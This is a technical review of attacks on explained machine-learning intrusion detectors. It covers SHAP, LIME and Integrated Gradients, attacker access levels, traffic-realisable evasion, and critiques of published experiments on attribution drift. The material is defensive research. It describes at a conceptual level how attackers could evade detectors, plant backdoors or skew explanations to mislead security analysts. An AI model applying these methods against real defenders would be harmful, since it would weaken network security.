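# Adversarial manipulation of explained intrusion detectors in live deployment

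## How an explained intrusion detector works and where an attacker can interfere

An intrusion detector scores activity on a network or computer as benign or malicious and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors compare traffic with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks, so they miss attacks that nobody has catalogued. Anomaly detectors flag departures from normal activity, so they can catch new attacks, but they raise many false alarms because nobody can say exactly where normal activity ends. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) attributes the turn toward machine learning to this difficulty, since a model can learn the boundary of normal activity from large volumes of recorded data.

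A trained model outputs a score, say 0.90, without a reason. The analyst who receives the alert may have to decide whether to cut a server off the network based on that number. Many designers therefore attach an explanation to each alert, usually a feature attribution, which gives a number for each input feature's contribution to that verdict.

An attacker can target a detector's explanations as well as its verdicts. In an evasion attack, which researchers have long studied, the attacker alters malicious input at run time so that the detector classifies it as benign. In a verdict-preserving attack, the detector still raises an alert but with the wrong explanation, so the analyst may dismiss a real intrusion or spend time on a false lead. Whether an attacker could do this against live traffic depends largely on what they can alter, which in turn depends on how the detector and its explainer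 work.

### From packets to the analyst's decision

Suppose a machine outside the network connects to a server's remote-login service, fails many times to log in, then succeeds and copies out a large file. A sensor records the packets. Software groups them into a flow, which is a summary record with the duration, byte counts, ports and flags. It also computes features such as the mean packet length and the bytes per second. A count of failed logins usually comes from the server's own log and is added to the record at this point. The model receives only these numbers.

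*XAI-SDN* (2026) describes a complete pipeline of this sort. It detects distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a victim with traffic, and is built for networks whose switches take instructions from a central controller. The software computes 80 statistical features for each flow and adds eight that measure the entropy of recent traffic, which is how evenly the traffic is spread over its possible values. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, turns the 88 numbers into a probability of attack. If the probability exceeds a threshold, an explainer computes attributions, and the system sends them with the alert to the dashboard of the security operations centre, the team that monitors the network.

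In this design, only flows above the threshold receive an explanation, so a false explanation can mislead the analyst only about flows that raise an alert. These include harmless flows that someone has altered to look like an attack. An attack flow that stays below the threshold produces no alert and no explanation. False explanations would also matter for flows below the threshold if the operator explained all traffic and searched the attributions for odd patterns, but that takes far more computation.

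The analyst's interpretation of the attributions is less mechanical. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) works through one malicious flow. Its duration and bytes per second push the score most strongly towards "attack", while the mean length of the packets sent pushes it slightly the other way. The paper then drafts a sentence for an analyst's report, describing long, high-volume transmission "consistent with exfiltrating behavior", meaning data theft. The attributions show only that duration and rate raised the score, and a nightly backup is also long and fast. Because the analyst has to infer what the traffic was doing, a modest change in the top-ranked features can lead to a different conclusion.

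The order of that list varies between explanation methods even when nobody interferes. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) reports on a neural network that sorts alerts already raised into important and irrelevant ones. It sorted 2,005 important and 1,980 irrelevant alerts correctly and marked 14 irrelevant ones as important. An analyst at the operations centre of TalTech, a university in Tallinn, picked out five features, and all four explanation methods found them significant but ranked them differently.

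There is little research on how analysts use such rankings. In their survey *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security. Of the works they classified, 58% aimed to help the people who use a model, but researchers tested explanations on users in only 14% of cases.

### SHAP and the two-feature example

SHAP is the attribution method that recurs most in this literature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took it from a problem in game theory: how to divide the winnings of a team among players who contributed jointly. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the model's score. For a model with a set $N$ of $M$ features, feature $i$ receives

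$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$S$ ranges over every set of features that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the rise in the score when feature $i$ also becomes known. The fraction is the share of all orders of learning the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The attribution $\phi_i$, called a Shapley value, is therefore the average rise from learning feature $i$ across all these orders.

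For example, a detector with two features, failed logins $F$ and bytes sent $B$, might score one flow 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.60 with $F$ alone, 0.20 with $B$ alone and 0.90 with both. Adding $F$ first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.60, a rise of 0.50. Adding it second raises the score from 0.20 to 0.90, a rise of 0.70. SHAP attributes the average of these rises, 0.60, to $F$. For $B$ the rises are 0.10 and 0.30, so its attribution is 0.20. The attributions add up to 0.80, the difference between the scores with both features and with neither. The separate effects, 0.50 and 0.10, account for 0.60 of this. The remaining 0.20 appears only when many failed logins and a large transfer occur together, and SHAP splits it evenly between the two features.

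Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions sum to the score, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same. The proof establishes how to divide the score once the values $v(S)$ are fixed, but not whether those values are sensible.

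Most models cannot score a record with a missing feature, so the explainer fills the gap with values from background data, a set of reference records. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) used 100 training records for this purpose. To find the score with $F$ alone, the explainer keeps the flow's count of failed logins, takes the byte count from each background record in turn, and averages the model's scores. The artificial inputs SHAP creates therefore combine values from the suspicious flow with values from reference records.

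Lundberg and Lee offer the averaging as an approximation that holds if the features are independent. Flow features are not independent, and *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that some are exact functions of others. For example, the packet count constrains the ratio of bytes to packets. A composite may take its bytes from one flow and its packets from another, with a ratio that fits neither flow.

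Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) distinguishes conditional SHAP, in which the known features influence the values that fill the gaps, from interventional SHAP, in which they don't. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version, arguing that removing a feature is an intervention and so calls for the plain average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) counters, in effect, that the model then has to extrapolate. If the third feature in the training data is always the product of the first two, the model has learned little about composites that break this rule, and its output for them can be almost anything.

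The second argument matters more for a detector under attack. Janzing and colleagues address what an attribution should mean, while the objection concerns inputs that never occur in real traffic but that the explainer queries constantly. Anyone who controls the model's behaviour on those inputs can distort the explanations of real flows. Scaffolding attacks do this by using a model that recognises the artificial queries and passes them to a harmless substitute.

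Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. The 88 features of the *XAI-SDN* detector form $2^{88}$ possible groups, about $3\times10^{26}$. For random forests and other tree ensembles, a variant called TreeSHAP works through the branches of the trees without listing every group. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a review that found TreeSHAP to be the dominant explainer for such models in industrial deployments. For other models, the explainer uses a sample of the groups.

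### LIME and Integrated Gradients

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates the model near one input with a simpler model that people can read. The explainer makes many altered copies of the input, obtains the model's score for each, and weights each copy less the farther it is from the original. The weight can be, for instance, $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and the width $\sigma$ sets what counts as near. The explainer then fits a weighted linear model to the scores, using a limited number of features, and the coefficients become the explanation. In a timing example, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies for a single explanation.

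LIME's explanation holds only close to the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that if the model is highly nonlinear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Lundberg and Lee object that the designer chooses the distance and the weighting by rule of thumb, so LIME's numbers need not sum to the score. An attacker can make more use of the fact that LIME's altered copies of the input are inputs that no network produced.

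Integrated Gradients works differently and suits neural networks, because it needs the model's gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input $x'$, which represents the absence of any signal, and draw a straight line from it to the real input $x$. With $f$ for the model, feature $i$ receives

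$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, the explainer adds up the gradients at points along the line from the baseline to the input, which takes 20 to 300 calls to the model, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. The attributions sum to the difference between the scores at the two ends. The intermediate points are the artificial inputs. For images, these are dimmed versions of the picture. For a flow, they can be odd, such as a flow of one and a half packets halfway between a baseline of zero and a flow of three.

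The baseline matters as much here as the background data do in SHAP, and *IG2* (2024) reports no consensus on how to choose it. Zero is a common choice, but the formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, so a feature whose real value is at or near zero then receives almost no attribution, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) observes. This is a problem for network traffic, where a zero can be important evidence. For example, when somebody probes closed ports, the victim may return no data, and an explanation with a zero baseline would give that zero no attribution.

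Sundararajan and colleagues also show that two sound methods can give different answers. Suppose the score is the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients credits the first feature with the whole score, because it alone sets the minimum, while the Shapley method credits each feature with half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". A changed explanation is therefore not by itself evidence of tampering, because the operator may have switched explainers.

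### Four levels of access, three outcomes

*SoK*, a 2024 survey by Noppel and Wressnegger, sorts attacks on explanations by what the attacker can manipulate and what the attacker wants. It distinguishes manipulation of the input, of the model, and of the whole system including the explainer. It counts poisoned training data as manipulation of the model, since poisoning changes the model indirectly. For an intrusion detector it makes sense to treat poisoning separately, because inserting records into a training set and replacing the model file require quite different access. That gives four levels of access: sending traffic, contributing training data, supplying or altering the model, and controlling the explainer or its background data.

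Noppel and Wressnegger classify attackers' aims by whether the attack changes the verdict, the explanation, or both. An explanation-preserving attack changes the verdict but keeps the explanation the same to hide the change. A prediction-preserving attack, called verdict-preserving above, changes only the explanation. A dual attack changes both. They set aside attacks that change the verdict without regard to the explanation. The table below puts these in the same column as explanation-preserving attacks because both leave the analyst with a wrong verdict.

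| Access | Wrong verdict | Wrong explanation, verdict unchanged | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending traffic | Altered attack traffic scores below the threshold | The alert appears, but changes in size or timing have moved the attributions to harmless features | A harmless flow raises an alert with convincing reasons |
| Contributing training data | Planted records teach the model to pass an attack | Planted records close to a target flow change its attributions | Planted records teach the model a trigger that changes both |
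| Supplying or altering the model | A trigger in the traffic switches the verdict to benign | The model scores traffic as before but yields false attributions | A trigger switches the verdict and the attributions |
| Controlling the explainer or its background data | Not possible by this means alone | Selected background records or a substitute explainer yield false reasons | Possible only with one of the other levels |

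The triggers in the table are chosen input patterns that activate backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that stays dormant until the trigger appears.

Some cells have been studied much more than others. Noppel and Wressnegger find that manipulation of the input is studied most often. They call poisoning aimed at explanations an open question. An attacker could surround a target record with planted ones, but this would take considerable effort to affect a few records. There may be slightly more research on poisoning than this suggests, since Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, list three works under training-data poisoning, one of the ten attack types in their survey. Neither survey is about intrusion detectors.

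An attacker who supplies the model has to get it past acceptance tests. Noppel and Wressnegger therefore require the altered model either to have accuracy on test data within a small margin of an unmanipulated model's or to give the same verdicts as that model on nearly all inputs. A buyer who checks only accuracy is checking a property that such an attacker deliberately preserves. For an attacker who controls the whole system, the task is trivial, since they can keep the original model's verdicts and attach any explanation to them.

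An attacker can also change the explanation less noticeably by altering the background data. In the two-feature example, if someone replaces the background records with ones that have many failed logins, the score with neither feature known might rise from 0.10 to 0.50, and the score with $B$ alone from 0.20 to 0.70. The other two scores stay at 0.60 and 0.90, so failed logins now receive 0.15 and bytes 0.25. This reverses the ranking, although the flow, the model and the verdict are unchanged. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, measured this kind of effect in audits for discrimination. By choosing the reference records selectively, they cut the attribution of a sensitive feature by up to 90% in relative terms without the selection being detected. In their setting, the party under audit picks the records, which an intruder cannot do unless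 someone grants that privilege.

An attack is also harder when the false explanation has to be more precise. Noppel and Wressnegger call an attack untargeted if any different explanation will do and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. Pushing failed logins out of the top five features might be enough to make an analyst hesitate. To make data theft resemble a backup, the attacker has to produce a specific set of attributions.

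Defending against one attack can make another easier. A natural defence is to require that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the explanation. This hinders an attacker who wants to change the explanation but keep the verdict, but it helps one who wants to flip the verdict and keep the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger note that requiring the explanation to change visibly whenever the verdict flips instead helps an attacker who wants to change both.

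An outside intruder normally has only the first of the four levels of access, and gets little feedback. elShehaby and Matrawy stress that outsiders do not see a detector's scores or verdicts, which rules out attacks that improve by trial and error. The intruder can still alter traffic blindly, with inconsistent results, or train a substitute model on similar data and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the target. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who used gradients. These limits apply most clearly to detectors that only raise alerts. A detector that also blocks connections shows the sender its verdict each time, even if the operator doesn't intend it to.

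Attributions are harder for an attacker to see than verdicts because they appear only on the defenders' dashboard. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, find that most published attacks on explanations assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, and they name developers and malicious insiders as the people who have this knowledge. An operator who installs a model from an outside supplier also gives that supplier the third level, and training on captured traffic gives everyone who sends traffic a small part of the second.

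### Changes that real packets can produce

Even at the first level, much of the research assumes attackers have more access than they do. A convenient experiment changes the numbers in a table of flow records and counts how many verdicts flip. Such a feature-space attack assumes direct access to the detector's inputs. As *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) explains, an outsider can delay or pad packets but cannot edit the record that the sensor derives from them. It therefore matters whether each experiment's changes are traffic-realisable, meaning that real packets could produce those feature values while the attack still works.

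Feature extraction turns real objects into lists of numbers. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that this process usually cannot be reversed, because many objects may share one list and some lists correspond to no object. An attacker who has computed an ideal list must still find a real object whose list comes close to it.

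Pierazzi and colleagues give four conditions for such an object. The attacker must be able to make the change. The altered object must still do its job, which here means that the logins work and the file arrives. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive any processing before the model, such as packet normalisation by a firewall. Altering the object also has side effects on features the attacker didn't mean to change. For example, padding one packet to raise the maximum packet length also raises the total bytes, the mean length and the bytes per second. In an explained detector, these side effects also affect the attributions, so an attacker who wants a particular explanation must account for all of them.

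Researchers enforce these limits to very different degrees. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* applies five attacks without checking that the resulting records are valid, and acknowledges that for network traffic this yields records no real flow could produce. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves attack flows towards the average benign flow. Without correction, this gives negative byte counts and fractions of a packet, so the experiment projects each record back into a plausible range. This removes those values, but the paper acknowledges that an attacker may still be unable to send the resulting flow.

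*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) goes further and permits changes to only 42 features, under the rule that an attacker controls what its own host sends and when, but not the victim's replies or how the protocol frames the exchange. The rule is sensible but still somewhat generous to the attacker, because the permitted features include flow duration, which depends partly on how fast the victim replies. Limiting which features can change also does not by itself keep them consistent with one another, so a total may no longer equal the sum of its parts.

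*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes from Pierazzi and colleagues' analysis that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve. That seems mostly right, but most feature-space experiments also cap the size of each change, a practice taken from image research, where large changes would be visible. Pierazzi and colleagues consider the cap less relevant for real objects, and a sender of packets can often make a large change. The four conditions do not amount to a defence either. In the same paper, Pierazzi and colleagues generated working Android malware that evaded a leading classifier and its hardened version, taking a few minutes per app. The result does not transfer directly to network traffic, where the victim responds to the attacker, but it shows that attacks may still be possible when nobody can invert the feature mapping.

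### What real time adds

A live detector must process traffic within a time limit. *XAI-SDN* updates its traffic statistics in constant time per packet and reports sub-millisecond processing, but explanations take more computation than scores. At 5,000 altered copies per alert, LIME would need five million model evaluations to explain a thousand alerts. To reduce this load, the operator can explain fewer flows, or draw fewer samples and keep a smaller set of background records. Fewer samples make the attributions noisier, which makes a deliberate shift in them harder to detect.

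Alert volume limits the analyst in the same way, and anyone who can send traffic can increase it. As more alerts arrive, the analyst has less time for each one and relies more on the top few features in the list.

The attacker must also choose packet sizes and delays before knowing what flow record they will produce, because the record is complete only when the conversation ends or the sensor cuts it off. By then the packets have been sent, and the attacker usually never sees the record. An experimenter working with a file of stored flows can try again.

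Legitimate traffic also changes, for example when an organisation adopts a new backup service or moves its mail to another provider, and a model trained on older traffic begins to make mistakes. This is called concept drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data. elShehaby and Matrawy found that retraining can weaken gradient-based evasion attacks, even when the new data contain no adversarial examples. A substitute model that an attacker trained months earlier may no longer closely resemble the target.

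Retraining has a more mixed effect on explanations. A retrained model may produce different attributions for the same flow, so a defender who notices a shift has to work out whether it comes from an attacker, a change in traffic or the model update. Background data also go stale, but if they are refreshed from recent traffic, some of that traffic may come from the intruder, who then has a small and uncertain influence on the records against which the explainer compares the next attack.

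## Altering traffic to change the verdict, the explanation or both

An outsider who can only send traffic has less access than any other attacker considered so far. Two studies measured how much an attacker could alter a security classifier's explanations by changing only the input, and their results seem to conflict. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mona Rajhans and Vishal Khawarey found that attributions moved even under changes too weak to flip the verdict. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) ran two attacks designed to move attributions, but the attributions hardly moved. The results differ partly because the two studies measured changes in explanations differently.

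### How well the verdicts held

Rajhans and Khawarey trained a small neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. XGBoost also combines decision trees, but it adds them one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. One of their four datasets describes phishing web addresses with 48 features. The other three contain network flows: UNSW-NB15 (43 features), NF-ToN-IoT (10) and HIKARI-2021 (83), which covers encrypted web traffic. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacker change each one by at most $\varepsilon$, which ranged from 0 to 0.30.

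Their Robustness Index summarises how the verdicts fare:

$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

$\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)$ is the model's accuracy on records that the attack has changed by up to $\varepsilon$, so the index is the average accuracy over all permitted sizes of change. If an attack has no effect, the index equals the model's ordinary accuracy. Because it is an average, the index can be well above zero even when accuracy collapses for larger changes. Under one attack, the random forest's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 fell almost to zero once $\varepsilon$ passed 0.167, yet its index was 0.184.

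The neural network has gradients, so it could be attacked with gradient-based methods. FGSM takes a single full-size step in the direction that raises the model's error. PGD takes several smaller steps and should do more damage, but on UNSW-NB15 it did less. The index was 0.733 under PGD and 0.692 under FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the way PGD trims steps that go too far. A simpler reason is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by only 0.10, a third of the largest permitted change. When they raised the step to 0.05, PGD did more damage than FGSM.

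Tree models have no usable gradients, so an attacker has to query them. ZOO changes one feature slightly at a time and estimates a gradient from the change in the model's score. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the error. HopSkipJump uses only the verdict and searches for the point where the verdict changes. The table gives the Robustness Index under each attack.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
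|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
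| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost looks almost invulnerable to ZOO, with an index of 0.980, but very weak against Square Attack, at 0.362. The first figure reflects a failure of the attack. A tree model's score is constant within each region of the feature space and jumps at the borders, so a small nudge usually leaves the score unchanged and ZOO ends up with a direction close to random. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 left the index flat.

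Each figure in the table comes from one run on 300 test records, or 120 for HopSkipJump, but Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison between ZOO and Square Attack with five random seeds. On every dataset, XGBoost's index averaged 0.53 to 0.58 higher under ZOO than under Square Attack, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. This is the best-supported result in the paper, and it matters to anyone buying a tree-based detector because a robustness test that used only ZOO would be almost useless.

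The Square Attack results are less informative about outside intruders, because the attack needs the model's score for every query, which an outsider does not see. It used 150 queries per record. HopSkipJump needs only verdicts, which a detector reveals when it blocks connections. Against XGBoost, HopSkipJump did much less damage than Square Attack on UNSW-NB15 and HIKARI-2021, but about as much on NF-ToN-IoT, which has only ten features to search. More queries might narrow the difference, but each one would send another suspicious flow to a live network.

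The changes are also hard to translate into real traffic. For UNSW-NB15, Rajhans and Khawarey converted the protocol, service and connection state from text into whole numbers. The attacks then shifted those numbers by fractions, so an altered record can have a protocol value between those of two real protocols. Scaling changes by the standard deviation can also make them unrealistically large. If nearly all flows carry less than 10 kilobytes but a few backups carry gigabytes, the standard deviation might be a megabyte, and a change of 0.30 standard deviations would be 300 kilobytes, thirty times the size of an ordinary flow. A sender could add that much padding, but subtracting it from an ordinary flow would leave a negative byte count. These unrealistic changes make the attacks look stronger than they would be on a network, while the small query budgets make them look weaker, and nobody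 has measured how far the two errors cancel.

Retraining helped some models. Rajhans and Khawarey enlarged the training set by a quarter with records altered by Square Attack. On phishing data, XGBoost's index rose from 0.372 to 0.755, but the random forest's fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarey compared only verdicts before and after, so it is unknown whether the retrained models also gave steadier explanations.

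### What the stability index measures

For explanations, Rajhans and Khawarey start from attribution drift. At change size $\varepsilon$, the drift of feature $i$ is

$$\Delta\Phi_i(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\phi_i(x_{\mathrm{adv}})-\phi_i(x)|\,\bigr],$$

the average over test records of how far the feature's SHAP value moves between the original record $x$ and its altered version $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$. Averaging over all $d$ features gives the mean drift $\bar D(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i\Delta\Phi_i(\varepsilon)$. The Explainability Stability Index is then

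$$\mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon .$$

Under ZOO, XGBoost scored lower than the random forest on all four datasets, for instance, 0.111 against 0.287 on the phishing dataset and 0.056 against 0.140 on HIKARI-2021. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that XGBoost's explanations are more fragile and suggest using the index to choose between models.

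The formula does not support that use, because it divides the drift by its own maximum. If drift grows in proportion to the size of the change, so that $\bar D(\varepsilon)=c\,\varepsilon$, the constant $c$ cancels and the index is always 0.5. A model whose attributions barely move therefore gets the same score as one whose attributions move a thousand times as far. More generally, if drift grows as $\varepsilon^p$, the index is $p/(p+1)$, which is 0.33 when drift follows the square root of the change and 0.67 when it follows the square. A low score means that most of the drift appears at small changes, whatever the size of that drift.

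Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the index captures the shape of the drift curve and suits comparisons within one model better than comparisons between models. However, their claim about XGBoost compares it with other models.

The lowest score, XGBoost's 0.056 on HIKARI-2021, illustrates the problem. The experiment used ten sizes of change from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations, which form nine equal intervals. If drift jumps to its maximum at the first non-zero size and stays there, joining the points with straight lines gives an index of $1-8.5/9$, or 0.056. No lower value is possible on that grid unless drift later falls. XGBoost's attributions had moved about as far as they ever would after a change of 0.033 standard deviations. An analyst would want to know whether the top five features were still the same, which the index doesn't measure.

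Raw drift is not directly comparable between models either. On HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack, the ranking reversed, with XGBoost scoring 0.176 and the random forest 0.093, although XGBoost's raw drift per feature was about ten times larger (0.063 to 0.101, against 0.008 to 0.010). Rajhans and Khawarey reasonably call the reversal an artefact of the normalisation. But they also note that the SHAP values are in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the random forest. A small change in log-odds corresponds to at most a quarter as much in probability, so XGBoost's drift would be at most about 0.016 to 0.025 on the random forest's scale. For a flow to which XGBoost assigns a probability of 0.99, it would be 0.001 or less, below the random forest's. Without a conversion for each record, the data don't show which model's explanations moved more.

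The ordering also varies with the seed. In five runs of 256 records, each with a different seed, the random forest had the higher index in all five on UNSW-NB15, four each on phishing and HIKARI-2021, and three on NF-ToN-IoT.

Under ZOO, XGBoost's accuracy on phishing stayed near 0.98 while its SHAP values changed, and Rajhans and Khawarey infer that an attack too weak to fool the classifier can still mislead the analyst. It can, but some of the change in SHAP values is unavoidable because they sum to a score in log-odds. If the probability of attack for an altered record drops from 0.99 to 0.80, the alert remains, but the log-odds fall from about 4.6 to 1.4. The SHAP values must then fall by 3.2 in total, though the order of the features may not change.

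It is also unclear how much of the drift the attack caused. The paper describes ZOO's changes to XGBoost's inputs as close to random noise. If noise of this size moves the attributions, ordinary day-to-day variation in traffic may move them too, without an attacker. The paper does not compare the attack with random changes of the same size, which would show how much an attacker adds. The experiment does establish that high accuracy under attack is not evidence of stable explanations.

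### Attacks built to keep the verdict

A verdict-preserving attack is designed to change the explanation but not the verdict. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, considered which combinations of verdict and explanation could deceive a person who sees both. An expert who can judge the input will notice a plainly wrong verdict or explanation, so the attacker has to look for ambiguous cases. Someone who cannot judge the input may accept any verdict or explanation. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no experiments. Security analysts do not fit neatly into either group, because they may know a great deal about attacks and still be unable to tell from a row of flow statistics whether the traffic was hostile.

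Vadillo and colleagues also point out that a correct diagnosis with the wrong explanation can lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. An analyst could make a similar mistake in the login example. If the explanation emphasises the large transfer and plays down the failed logins, the analyst might block the transfer but leave the guessed password in use.

Mia and Pritom state the attacker's objective formally. Let $f$ be the model and $g(x)$ the explanation of its output for input $x$. The attacker picks a target explanation $g^*$ and looks for an altered input $x'$ that satisfies

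$$f(x')\approx f(x),\qquad D\bigl(g(x'),g^*\bigr)<\tau,\qquad D\bigl(g(x'),g(x)\bigr)>\delta .$$

$D$ measures the distance between two explanations. The first condition keeps the verdict the same, the second brings the explanation within $\tau$ of the target, and the third requires it to differ from the original explanation by more than $\delta$. The altered input should also differ from the original input in only a few features and stay within the range of real data.

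How much freedom the attacker has depends on the model. Take the simplest case, a linear model that adds up a weight $w_i$ times each feature. Learning feature $i$ then raises the score by the same amount whatever else is known, so the Shapley average reduces to

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i),$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the feature's average in the background data. Suppose each failed login has weight 0.5 and each megabyte sent 0.2, and the background averages are 1 login and 5 megabytes. A flow with 9 failed logins and 15 megabytes gives the logins 4.0 and the transfer 2.0. The attacker cannot reduce the 4.0 without guessing fewer passwords. They can send more than 25 megabytes, though, which lifts the transfer above 4.0 and into first place. The score rises as well, so the attacker hides the more revealing feature by making the alert stronger. This is an awkward trade, but a sender of packets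 could make it.

In a nonlinear model, one feature's attribution also depends on the values of the others, so an attacker may be able to lower that attribution without changing the feature itself. Gradient-based explanations can be particularly unstable. According to work cited by Vadillo and colleagues, this is because complex networks have irregular decision boundaries, so a small step can sharply change the gradient's direction while the input stays on the same side of the boundary. The effect is well documented for images. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Tamam, Lapid and Sipper manipulated explanations of image classifiers through small visual changes that hardly affected the network's output.

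Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, applied this kind of attack to security data. Their attacker does not know the model's internals and targets gradient-based explainers such as Integrated Gradients. According to Mia and Pritom, the attacker first learns from a small dataset what typical inputs and explanations look like. An optimiser then searches for the smallest distortion that moves the explanation towards the attacker's target explanation while keeping the altered input close to realistic data. Kuppa and Le-Khac report success on three security datasets, both at misleading the explainer alone and at misleading it together with the classifier.

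"Black box" here means the attacker lacks the model's weights and architecture. The attacker still needs a sample of explanations to learn their distribution, and an outsider could get one only from a substitute detector.

### The attempt to reproduce the result

Mia and Pritom tested six published attacks on explanations, using four datasets covering phishing sites, intrusions, malware and fraudulent online shops. Four of the attacks, in which the attacker controls the model or the explainer's data, generally succeeded in hiding a chosen feature. The other two change only the input.

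One of these is the method of Kuppa and Le-Khac, which Mia and Pritom rebuilt from its description because no code was available. They attacked a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, explained it with Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, and allowed changes only to numerical features. An attempt counted as a success if the verdict stayed the same and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new explanation and the target was below 0.05. This divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another.

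According to Mia and Pritom, the original paper reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on 1,000 test samples from Drebin, a collection of Android malware. The rebuilt attack succeeded on four of the 50 samples from the online shops (8%) and on none of the 50 samples from each of three other datasets. It took 1.87 hours for the 50 shop samples and 22.13 hours for the 50 malware samples, or about 27 minutes per malware sample.

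Even the four successes are doubtful. The formal objective requires the new explanation to differ from the original, but an attempt counted as a success if the new explanation was merely near the target. In the one success that Mia and Pritom show, the feature ranks before and after had a Spearman correlation of 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. With the twelve features in that dataset, this amounts to three or four swaps between neighbours, so the explanation was probably close to the target to begin with.

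Success under this rule corresponds only loosely to what an analyst sees. In the two-feature example from the previous section, failed logins had an attribution of 0.60 and bytes 0.20, which are shares of 75% and 25%. If the target is an even split, an explanation of 65% and 35% falls below the 0.05 limit and counts as a success, though failed logins still come first. If the target is 25% and 75%, an explanation of 45% and 55% counts as a failure, even though it puts bytes first, which might be enough for an attacker.

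The other input-only attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered copies, selects those nearest the goal, and mixes and mutates them to form the next generation. The attack alters a single input at run time and doesn't touch the training data, although Mia and Pritom label it a data-poisoning attack. The attack's goal combines the distance between the attributions and their targets with a measure of how much the order of the features differs. The idea comes from Baniecki and Biecek, who used it against SHAP explanations of an XGBoost model.

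The feature ranks hardly changed here either. In the example shown, a logistic regression on malware data, the correlation between old and new ranks was 0.92, and most of the changes were among the less important features. In the other cases, the correlation was between 0.95 and 1. Some of the altered feature values were far above any in the original data.

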